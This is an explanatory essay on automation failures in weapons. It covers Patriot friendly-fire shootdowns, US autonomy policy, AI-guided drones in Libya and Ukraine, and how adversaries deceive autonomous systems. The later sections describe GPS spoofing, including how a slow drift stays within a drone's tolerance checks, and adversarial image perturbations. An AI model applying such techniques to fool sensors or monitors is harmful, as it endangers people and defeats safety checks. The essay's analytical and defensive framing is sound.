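### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed the Patriot's record in the war. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles did any damage. The committee called this a substantial success. It also counted a third friendly fire incident, in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy one.

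The committee found three main shortfalls. First, the Mode 4 identification friend or foe (IFF) system performed very poorly. Second, American air defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, the Patriot operated largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust the software. The committee thought this necessary under heavy missile attack, but it did not suit Iraq, where there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

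That ratio greatly affects whether a crew should trust the software's alarms. Suppose, to use an invented error rate, that the software mistakes one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile. In a heavy attack with 100 missiles and 50 friendly flights, there will probably be no false alarms, and a crew that trusts every alarm will do well. With 9 missiles and 41,000 friendly flights, the same software produces about 41 false alarms, so more than four alarms in five are wrong and trusting every alarm is a bad policy.

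The committee therefore recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training, but did not suggest switching the automation off. A crew that hesitates over every alarm will sometimes delay firing at a real missile, and the coalition wanted to hit Iraqi missiles at high altitude in case they carried chemical warheads.

### What the 2016 list covers

The causes of the two shootdowns match the list in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" only in part.

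| What went wrong | Closest problem in the 2016 paper |
|---|---|
| The classification criteria were broad enough to fit a descending jet | Negative side effects: the rules gave too little weight to sparing friendly aircraft |
| Software and drills for heavy missile attacks met a sky full of friendly aircraft | Distribution shift |
| The Patriot crew had about a minute to check the computer's label for the Tornado | Scalable oversight |
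| The Army taught crews to fire early and trust the system | None |
| The battery that hit the Tornado lacked communications equipment and Mode 1 codes | None |
| The Tornado's transponder failed without a cockpit warning | None |
| Planners routed aircraft without regard to the batteries | None |
| Nobody fixed an IFF weakness that exercises had already revealed | None |

Three of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) match the Patriot accidents, but only loosely. The paper is about systems that learn from data, while people programmed the Patriot's criteria. The other two problems, reward hacking and unsafe exploration, have no counterpart because the Patriot's software wasn't learning. Scalable oversight, one of the three that match, is mostly about supervising a system during training when each check takes a lot of time or money. The Patriot crew that hit the Tornado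 had a single check to make and could not do it properly in the time they had.

The other causes concern training, supply, maintenance and command, where Raji and Dobbe also looked to explain the Uber and Tesla crashes. The crews' trust in the software resembles automation bias, but that term usually describes a habit people slip into, whereas the Army had taught these crews to trust the software. The IFF weakness is harder to excuse. The Defense Science Board noted that the same poor performance had appeared in many training exercises and was puzzled that it never attracted "enough resolve and support" for a thorough repair. Better methods for discovering flaws would not have helped, because this one was already well known.

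Fixing just one of the technical causes might still have prevented the accident. With tighter criteria, the computer might never have labelled the Tornado a missile, regardless of the crew's training. The British board was also sure that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. Several things had to go wrong together to kill the two men, so it makes little sense to ask whether the machine or the organisation was to blame.

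Friendly fire of this kind has continued. In December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg fired on two friendly F/A-18s in the Red Sea after its crew mistook them for anti-ship missiles, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. According to Task & Purpose, Navy investigators called the incident "preventable" and thought physiological and psychological factors might have impaired the watch team's understanding. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes someone calling "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, according to U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. The statement doesn't include the weapon or the cause. Such mistakes shouldn't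 all be blamed on automation, because tired people with a crowded radar picture make them too.

### One flaw in a thousand drones

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who had worked on the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argued in 2016 that automation changes how far such a mistake can spread. A soldier who misidentifies a target may realise it after the first shot, and the soldier in the next trench may not make the same mistake. A machine with a flaw repeats its mistake whenever the same conditions recur, until someone stops it, and so does every machine running the same software. In simplified form:

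expected wrongful attacks = wrongful attacks per unit per hour × hours until someone intervenes × number of units with the flaw

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an enemy starts covering its lorries with a new kind of tarpaulin, which makes the software confuse buses with lorries. Each unit running the software now makes a wrongful attack once every ten hours on average.

| | Wrongful attacks per unit per hour | Hours until someone intervenes | Units | Expected wrongful attacks |
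|---|---|---|---|---|
| One battery with an attentive officer | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 |
| A thousand drones that obey a recall signal | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 50 |
| A thousand drones out of radio contact | 0.1 | 5 | 1,000 | 500 |

The officer will most likely halt a single battery before it hits anything by mistake. Across a thousand drones, the same flaw would produce about 50 wrongful attacks in the same half hour. If nobody can intervene, ammunition limits the number of attacks. A drone with a single warhead can attack only once, but at this rate about 390 of the thousand would still have made a wrongful attack within five hours.

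The average number of wrongful attacks doesn't show whether they would happen separately or all at once. Suppose an army has a thousand drones, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a manufacturing fault that causes wrongful attacks. On average one drone is faulty, and the operators eventually find it and learn from it. Now suppose the same one-in-a-thousand chance applies to a fault in the software that all the drones share. Over many armies, the average number of wrongful attacks is the same, but 999 armies out of a thousand have none, and in the remaining one every drone goes wrong on the same afternoon. Years of trouble-free flying would reassure all thousand armies, including the one with the faulty software.

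There are two fair replies to Scharre's argument. First, humans can share errors too, as the Patriot crews did after they had all learned to trust the same system. Second, shared software is easier to correct. Once engineers understand the tarpaulin problem, they can repair every drone overnight with an update, whereas retraining a thousand soldiers takes months. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and the drones may have been flying for five hours by then.

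The Patriot shootdowns were a mild case by this measure. A person approved each launch, so a battery could not keep firing at friendly aircraft by itself, and there were only about 60 batteries. Even so, the Defense Science Board pointed out that, given the number of batteries and flights, the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could be expected to occur.

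### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012. The current public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its guidelines aim to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning attacks on people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. The Federation of American Scientists quoted the same aim from the original in 2012. The Patriot shootdowns are a useful test of the directive because a shot at a friendly jet is the kind of attack it is meant to prevent, though the directive is not presented as a response to them.

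The directive's best-known provision is that the people who command or operate a weapon with autonomous functions must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force with it. The directive does not define "appropriate". Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which American diplomats defended this vagueness by saying that the right level depends on the circumstances. The standard does not require a human in the loop. A commander could exercise judgment by choosing the area, the hours and the kind of target, then release a weapon that picks individual targets without further human approval.

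Even military officers have misunderstood the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that Pentagon policy required a human to authorise the engagement at some point. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that Pelini was "simply wrong". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons either. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023), a trade news site, that the policy exists so that the department can develop and field them safely and lawfully if it needs to.

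The directive consists mostly of procedures. Weapons must go through realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, including analysis of unexpected behaviour. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what the system is doing, and switch its functions on and off. After a weapon enters service, its owners must watch for changes in its surroundings that call for new tests. If an autonomous weapon needs senior approval, officials must also verify before it enters service that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

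These provisions address several of the causes of the accidents in Iraq. Training that covered the software's limits under realistic conditions would have included false alarms, and someone monitoring the surroundings might have noticed the heavy friendly air traffic, which totaled 41,000 flights. Testing alone would have helped less. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, so a trial with a thousand friendly flights under the same conditions would have had only about a 5% chance of producing a shootdown.

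Autonomous weapons outside the exempt categories also need approval from senior officials twice. Before formal development, a weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before it enters service, the other two must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials check its design, its risks to people and objects that are not targets, the test plans or results, and its legality. A later version needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

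The directive exempts four groups of weapons from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people in them against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as their intended targets are objects
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels against objects
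- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, such as jammers

A Patriot battery defending troops against missiles would probably qualify for an exemption whether it fired automatically or waited for its crew. Its intended targets are objects, even if it hits two people by mistake. The exemption makes military sense because an incoming missile leaves no time for a slow decision. But with this exemption, the senior review would probably not have covered the weapon involved in the best-known accidents of this kind. The rules on testing, training and human judgement would still have applied.

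Where the review is compulsory, the deputy defence secretary can waive it "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the four reviewing officials may request a waiver, and the clause sets no time limit on waivers. A waiver does not cover the separate requirements for testing and human judgement. Outsiders cannot easily tell how the Pentagon uses the review or the waiver, because in 2023 it told DefenseScoop that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. According to Just Security, a natural reading of the directive is that the United States does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons. That reading seems too generous, since the directive sets out how officials could approve such a weapon, though Just Security also notes that no one has reported a case.

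The testing required by the American rule reduces the rate of wrongful attacks, and its limits on time and area, along with usable controls, shorten the wait for someone to intervene. But the rule does not limit how many identical weapons can be in use at once. Ordering ten thousand more of an approved drone does not by itself trigger a new senior review, although it multiplies the damage a shared flaw could do.

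### The overdue update and the Senate's rules

The directive is department policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress. The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 set a 90-day deadline for an update, which passed on 3 September, and requires a review every year to keep pace with AI. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, and argues that the definitions should cover the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as well as the weapon itself.

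In early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the 2023 version was still the latest one publicly known. The Pentagon may have issued a new text without publishing it.

The memorandum calls for reliable and controllable AI, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. But it also calls for faster adoption and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which an official seeking speed could take to include the senior review. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that the memorandum leaves accountability with the military chain of command and gives none to outside regulators. The British board's findings suggest a weakness in that arrangement, because the Patriot crew was accountable to its chain of command and had obeyed it, and the instructions were part of the problem.

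Congress might write some of the rules into law. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which includes a section on autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) says the draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology while tightening the conditions. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds detail about what this requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected its targets. The draft would also make the existing review process law and forbid the use of AI or autonomy in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

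The requirement for supervision could matter most. The directive's AI principles already include the ability to deactivate a misbehaving system, but the directive also allows weapons that need no further input once activated. A law requiring every weapon to permit supervision might rule out drones that fly beyond radio contact, or a link that works until the enemy jams it might be enough to comply. In the calculation, that is the difference between half an hour and five hours.

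The committee also wants a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could reveal a shared flaw after the first strange incident, before the flaw kills anyone. The flaw might still go unrepaired, as the long-known IFF weakness did. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that weapons perform as expected in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

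The draft came largely from a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The House committee's version is less detailed and would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues. The Arms Control Association was unsure whether the full Congress would pass the Senate rules.

### A command that does not exist yet

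The Senate committee's draft also called for a new command for robotics and autonomous systems. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star commander. The Pentagon set up a team called Project Agincourt to prepare for the command and said it would seek the necessary legislation, with 1 October 2027 as the target date. Hegseth did not create the command that day, despite the headline of Vincent (2026), *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*.

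The Autonomous Warfare Command still did not exist in early December. Vincent (2026) explains in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new unified combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. A Pentagon memo of 30 November set 31 December as the date for conferring with Congress about the command's powers and 7 January 2027 as the deadline for nominating its first commander. According to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation does not come. The Pentagon could presumably start much of the work that way, though without the full legal standing of a combatant command.

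The planned command's mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems quickly. That would increase the number of units in the calculation of scale, and their software may also change more often. Hegseth wants soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs to adapt weapons in fast cycles, as Ukraine has done. Frequent updates can remove a flaw from thousands of drones or introduce one. Under the 2023 directive, an autonomous weapon whose algorithms have changed substantially may need two new senior approvals before it returns to service. A unit that has to respond to a new enemy tactic within days could not wait for them. The Pentagon would then have to speed up the review, use the waiver often, or classify more changes as too small to need new approval.

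## Drones that attack without a radio link in Libya and Ukraine

A person gave the order to fire in both Patriot shootdowns. In March 2021, United Nations investigators described drones in Libya that might have attacked without such an order. That summer, news sites went much further than the investigators had and announced the arrival of killer robots.

### What the UN panel wrote about the Kargu-2

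The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone with four rotors and an explosive charge. It is a loitering munition, which waits over an area and then dives into a target. The UN's 548-page *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) contains a few sentences about the autonomous drones. Rešlová reprints those sentences in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study for law students. They concern an offensive in March 2020, when forces of the UN-recognised government in Tripoli drove back General Khalifa Haftar's fighters.

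The panel reported that uncrewed combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, and other loitering munitions, "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating fighters. It said the autonomous weapons were set up to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

Because of the "or", the first statement doesn't establish which weapon attacked whom. The second describes how the drones could operate but doesn't name an occasion when one attacked with its link off. The panel also didn't write that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The passage mentions "significant casualties", which The Verge, in an article Rešlová also reprints, took to refer to losses among Haftar's forces in general. But the sentence seems to be about Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems.

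The headlines went further. Axios published *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021), though the article noted that it was unclear whether any soldiers had died. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* added "with no human input" to its headline, and Business Insider called the drone "rogue", which implies that it had disobeyed someone.

The drone's maker, the Turkish state-owned company STM, denied the story. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel until the last moment, according to EurAsian Times (2021). He said the drone used autonomy only to navigate and to tell humans, animals and vehicles apart. In July, STM (2021) narrowed this to navigation alone. İsmail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency, also denied that the drone attacked autonomously,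 but TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as saying the capability was technically possible. Before the dispute, STM had advertised machine learning that could respond to targets such as a "vehicle, person etc." A company has reason to exaggerate its software to buyers and play it down to critics, so neither the advertising nor the denial is good evidence of what happened in Libya.

Better witnesses might not have helped much. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that an autonomous drone looks the same from the ground as a piloted one. If the Kargu-2 only locked on to a target and followed it, it was more like a heat-seeking missile than a robot soldier. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer in London, added that long-range missiles and howitzers had fired in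 the same fighting, so it is hard to attribute any death to a drone. To show that a machine chose to kill someone, investigators would need to establish which mode a particular drone was flying in, what its software selected, and that this drone rather than a shell killed the victim, but the panel gave little technical detail.

In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the legal scholar Hitoshi Nasu argues that this debate matters less than whether such a drone can comply with the law of armed conflict. Haftar's fighters were retreating, and the law forbids attacks on fighters who are unconscious or trying to surrender. Image recognition may fail to detect that a man lying beside a rifle is badly hurt. That failure would matter just as much if a pilot had launched the drone and lost contact a minute before it struck.

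### Why jamming favours guidance on board

The UN panel also reported that a Turkish jammer had neutralised Haftar's own drones. In Ukraine, both armies use jamming on a far larger scale, and both have looked for drones that can work without a radio link.

A remotely piloted drone sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands. A jammer fills the same frequencies with noise. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so which signal the drone receives better depends on its position. If the pilot is 10 kilometres away and a jammer of equal power is 500 metres ahead, the jammer is 20 times closer, and in open air its signal reaches the drone 400 times stronger. The link therefore tends to fail during the final approach, when the pilot needs it most. A drone flying at 30 metres per second needs about 17 seconds to cover those 500 metres, and in that time a lorry driving at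 10 metres per second moves about 170 metres.

Onboard software can steer a drone through those 17 seconds. The Bumblebee, made by a venture backed by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, can still hit a target if it loses its pilot's signal after someone has pointed it at that target, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, which summarises New York Times reporting. Ukrainian start-ups sell similar bolt-on modules for cheap drones. In August 2026, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment made the same claim about his side's drones in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*. These accounts come from makers and soldiers, but the principle is simple enough to be believable.

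Some drones in Ukraine are instead controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer cannot affect. But each one still needs a pilot, and pilots have become prime targets. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) lists less reliance on human operators and resistance to jamming among the benefits both armies hope to gain from AI. The shortage of soldiers helps explain why armies want drones to begin attacks alone, as well as finish them alone when jamming cuts the radio link.

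### Following, recognising and searching

News reports use "AI drone" for at least three functions, which a single drone may combine.

The simplest method is to follow a target that a person has chosen. The pilot marks an object on the screen and the software stores its appearance. In each new video frame, the software finds the most similar patch nearby and steers the drone to keep it in the centre. It can do this without classifying the object, for example as a tank or a tractor. Because a person selected the target, the drone counts as a semi-autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definitions, even if the radio link fails a second later.

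Software must be trained on many images to recognise a class of target. It can then label part of a picture "military truck" or "person" with some degree of confidence. The weapon is still semi-autonomous if a pilot then decides whether to attack, but if the label alone triggers the attack, the software has selected the target.

In the third case, the drone searches an area and attacks whatever matches its list. The operator chooses the area and the kinds of target but may never learn which object the drone found. This drone is an autonomous weapon under the definitions used by the Pentagon and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Under the ICRC's definition, a general "target profile" triggers the weapon, and the user does not choose the specific target or the precise time and place.

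Most AI guidance in Ukraine belongs to the first group. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that until the summer of 2026 the armies had used machine vision at scale only to lock on to targets an operator had already chosen. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes partial autonomy, with people still central to decisions to attack. Ukrainian soldiers say the same in Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026), though an army at war would probably say this whether or not it was true.

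### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about a single Ukrainian test of the third function two years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that the test used ten drones. They reportedly flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator mode", in which they were to find and attack any target in a given area. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar and treats it as unconfirmed.

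The evidence that these drones killed anyone is indirect. According to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), piloted drones flew over afterwards and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the observers concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. They may be right, but the soldiers could have died in another attack, since Lawfare describes a constant hum of enemy and friendly drones over the battle for Chasiv Yar. The account also comes from a man who sells drones, speaking at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. It is still stronger than the Libyan evidence in one respect, because someone who says he knows how the drones were programmed has stated that they chose their own targets.

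Good figures on how widely these drones are used and how well they perform are lacking. *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) repeats a Ukrainian report of "mass use", which is not a count. According to InternetUA, nobody outside the Chasiv Yar test knows how well the quadcopters picked and hit targets compared with human pilots. For the simpler drones, no reliable public comparison has settled how hit rates differ with and without onboard guidance.

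Such a comparison could also easily mislead. Suppose that tracking raises the hit rate from 50% to 55% without jamming, and from 10% to 30% with it. A sensible unit would save its guided drones for the jammed sectors, so perhaps 90% of guided flights meet jamming, but only 10% of ordinary flights do. The guided drones then hit on 32.5% of flights and the ordinary ones on 46%, although tracking helps in both conditions. A maker who compares guided drones on a quiet test range with ordinary ones at the front will instead overstate the benefit of tracking. Hit rates also count any strike on the object the drone aimed at, even if that object was a civilian bus.

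### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented wrongful attack so far happened on 6 July 2026, when Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One crashed into a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Kramer (2026) investigated the case for the New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian officers and drone experts said operators had sent the drone to that station, but near the end of its flight it picked its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks.

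They had several reasons for thinking so.

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.
- The drones contained Jetson Orin modules, small computers from the American chip company Nvidia that cost a few hundred dollars and can run image recognition.
- The memory was not encrypted. Investigators said they found terrain pictures for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone had learned to attack.

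Nvidia confirmed that the modules in the newspaper's photographs were its own. But those photographs showed two other drones that had failed to explode, and Meduza points out that the wreckage of the fatal one does not appear in the article. Ukrainian officials, who are a party to the war, also supplied the interpretation of the code. Missing antennas show that nobody was steering by radio, but they alone can't establish whether a drone chose its target or flew to fixed coordinates, so that judgment depends largely on the code.

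Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system killed civilians. The evidence for a possible earlier case is much weaker and justifies little more than an investigation. It comes from *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in the OECD's online incident monitor. According to the entry's machine-written summary, another Russian drone model attacked groups of people, including at markets.

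Even if the Ukrainian account of 6 July is entirely accurate, the drone's category is debatable. The operators chose the petrol station but left the software to select a propane tank there. The propane tanks at one named station could well count as a "specific target group" under the Pentagon's definition, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous. By the ICRC's test it looks autonomous, since anything resembling a propane tank could trigger the attack. The answer depends largely on whether the drone would have searched elsewhere if it had found no tank at the station.

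On the Ukrainian account, the drone was heading for the kind of object it had been trained to hit and failed to get round a building, so the deaths do not fit the usual fear that such weapons will mistake a child for a soldier. The failure to avoid the building was an accident, but the petrol station was chosen deliberately. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been trying out these drones on petrol pumps and propane tanks as well as on military recruitment centres. Unless the station had some military use, targeting it was misuse, and a drone that worked perfectly would have blown up the tanks with people standing around them.

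Human Rights Watch documented at least 45 Russian drone strikes in two districts of Kherson that appeared to target civilians deliberately. Keeping a human in the loop would not have stopped operators with that aim. But the attack in Zaporizhzhia lacked one possible safeguard, a pilot who could have called it off on seeing the student.

### Errors that software can reduce

Autonomous drones usually misidentify targets because conditions in the field differ from those in their training data, a problem called distribution shift. One Ukrainian expert told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia drone had been trained in virtual reality. Programmers can easily simulate any number of tanks, but only in the light and weather they think to include. At the front, the same software has to recognize vehicles in smoke and snow, under camouflage nets, and with cages welded over them.

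A drone that searches an area has many more chances to be wrong than one that tracks a target its pilot has marked, because it examines every object along its way. When smoke drifts across the camera's view, a tracker may switch from the marked lorry to a van beside it. That is dangerous, but it can happen only if the van is close by in the last few seconds of the flight.

Suppose such a drone recognises 90% of military lorries and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for them. Its route covers 5 military lorries and 200 civilian vehicles in random order, and it attacks the first match. On average the route contains 4.5 correct matches and 2 false ones, so about 31% of such drones would attack a civilian vehicle. With only 10 civilian vehicles on the route, the figure falls to about 2%. The software is the same in both cases, and the difference comes from the area the commander chooses.

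Nasu similarly concludes that commanders could avoid most of the difficulty of telling fighters from civilians by using the Kargu-2 only where they expect no civilians. In 2021 the ICRC said that armies mostly did use autonomous weapons away from civilians, against military objects, for short periods and under close supervision. A drone without an antenna in a city of several hundred thousand people flies only for a short time, but it is near civilians and not under close supervision.

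A drone without an antenna has no radio link to jam, but its operators can't recall it either, even after someone has noticed a flaw it shares with other drones. Radio silence may also give a city less warning of an attack. Zakharchenko reports that the new drones may evade conventional detection systems.

### Pressure that grows as the software improves

Better software reduces misidentification, but it also increases the pressure to remove the pilot. As long as pilots hit their targets more often than software does, an army has a selfish reason to keep them. Once the software is about as good, keeping a pilot means risking a trained soldier whom the enemy is hunting and relying on a radio link that may fail. The pilot can still notice a bus stop beside the target, but that mainly benefits civilians on the other side.

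Both armies feel this pressure. Ukraine is running out of soldiers, and its former commander Valeriy Zaluzhnyi thought it must win the race for autonomy by 2027, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. Meduza reports that Ukraine has been testing drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets, with no reported deaths from those tests. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) considers a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones plausible within a few years and worries that these incentives will push aside human decisions about proportionality and civilians. An employee of a Ukrainian guidance company discussed this trend in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), whose headline means that it is no longer possible to stop the development.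 The company would lose business if development stopped, but its Russian rivals presumably also think it cannot be stopped.

Some experts welcome the trend. They told Kramer that future weapons should be required to carry AI, because a drone that checks its target before striking is safer than a shell that hits whatever is there. Such a drone may well be safer than artillery, but it is less clear that it is safer than a drone with a human pilot, whom the new drones replace. If the experts are right, there is a humanitarian reason to build more of these drones, in addition to the military ones.

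This is a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because Ukraine could not end the race by giving up autonomous drones on its own, and would probably lose more soldiers if it tried. The choice of target on 6 July was not a structural risk by their test, because Russia could stop sending drones to petrol stations whatever Ukraine did.

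## Attacks on autonomous systems: false signals, altered images and planted instructions

Patriot batteries shot down friendly jets in 2003 without anyone trying to deceive them, but in a war someone usually is trying to deceive such systems. Jamming, which both armies use heavily in Ukraine, only blocks a signal. Other attacks leave a system running and feed it false information through its navigation receiver, its camera, its training data or the text it reads. To prevent these attacks, engineers have to measure something different from what they measure to prevent accidents.

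### Average error and worst-case error

An ordinary test estimates how often a system goes wrong under the conditions its developers expect. Let e(x) be 1 if the system gets an input x wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let p(x) be how often x turns up in normal use, as a share of all inputs. Then:

average error = sum of p(x) × e(x) over all inputs x

An adversary doesn't pick inputs at random. From the set A of inputs they are able to produce, they look for one that the system gets wrong:

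worst-case error = largest value of e(x) for any x in A

A rare mistake hardly affects the average, but a single mistake inside A raises the worst-case error from 0 to 1.

Suppose a model that sorts vehicles into military and civilian labels 9,900 of 10,000 test photographs correctly. All 100 mistakes are photographs of military lorries under a striped tarpaulin, which the model labels as buses. Its accuracy will stay near 99% in use as long as striped tarpaulins remain that rare. But if the enemy learns about this weakness and covers all its lorries with striped tarpaulins, the model will miss every one, even though the test result was correct and the software hasn't changed.

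Finding such a weakness can take little effort. If each new pattern has an independent 1% chance of fooling the model, an enemy who tries 300 patterns in private has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then use it every time. Raising the model's accuracy to 99.9% only increases the number of trials from 300 to about 3,000, which a computer can run quickly. The enemy needs a copy of the model, or a similar one, but weapons are often captured, and their memory may be unencrypted, as it was in the Russian drones that Ukrainian investigators examined in July 2026.

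The worst case also depends on what A includes. No camera can recognise a lorry parked inside a shed, so a requirement to withstand every possible trick would rule out every system. Security engineers therefore write a threat model, a description of what they expect an adversary to be able to do, but the adversary may do something it doesn't cover.

Altered inputs are a kind of distribution shift. Amodei and colleagues worried most about "silent and unpredictable" errors under such a shift, when a system gives no sign that anything is wrong. An adversary deliberately searches for inputs that cause silent errors, which weather causes only occasionally.

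### A helicopter drone and a false position

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The signals travel at the speed of light, so a timing error of one microsecond changes the measured distance to a satellite by 300 metres. Someone who broadcasts convincing copies with slightly wrong timing can change the position the receiver computes. A University of Texas team demonstrated this weakness in civil GPS, the open version of the American system. The team explained in Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace* that civil GPS had no protection against such copies because its signals carried no proof of origin.

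On 19 June 2012, the team, led by Todd Humphreys, demonstrated the attack on an 80,000-dollar helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The US Department of Homeland Security had invited them. The transmitter was half a mile away according to GPS World, and about half a kilometre away according to Scientific American. The forged signals indicated that the hovering drone was climbing. Its autopilot corrected by descending, and a safety pilot had to take over to prevent a crash. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) called this the first demonstration that an outsider could commandeer a drone's GPS signals.

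The receiver and the autopilot both worked as their makers intended. Thousands of hours of ordinary test flights would probably not have revealed the problem, because those flights don't include forged satellite signals.

Iran claimed it used spoofing to capture an American surveillance drone in December 2011, but the University of Texas at Austin described the claim as unproven. The university's own test doesn't settle the question, because the team attacked a civil receiver, and American military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to forge.

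Encryption and digital signatures are the most direct defence. In July 2025 Europe's Galileo satellites began offering civil users a navigation message with a signature that receivers can check. The signature proves that the message came from a satellite, but an attacker can still record a genuine signal and rebroadcast it late.

A drone can also compare its satellite position with the position calculated from its motion sensors. These sensors drift, so the software has to tolerate some disagreement, and a patient attacker can stay within the tolerance. Suppose the software accepts a disagreement that grows by up to one metre per second. A false signal that pushes the position sideways by half a metre per second never triggers an alarm, and after ten minutes the drone is 300 metres off course. Comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain avoids the drift, but cameras don't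 work well in fog, and an enemy can deceive them too.

### Invisible noise and visible stickers

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy and colleagues, 2013) reported that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make image recognition software mislabel it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation. In its best-known example, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 58% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99% confidence after the researchers added a faint pattern that looks like noise.

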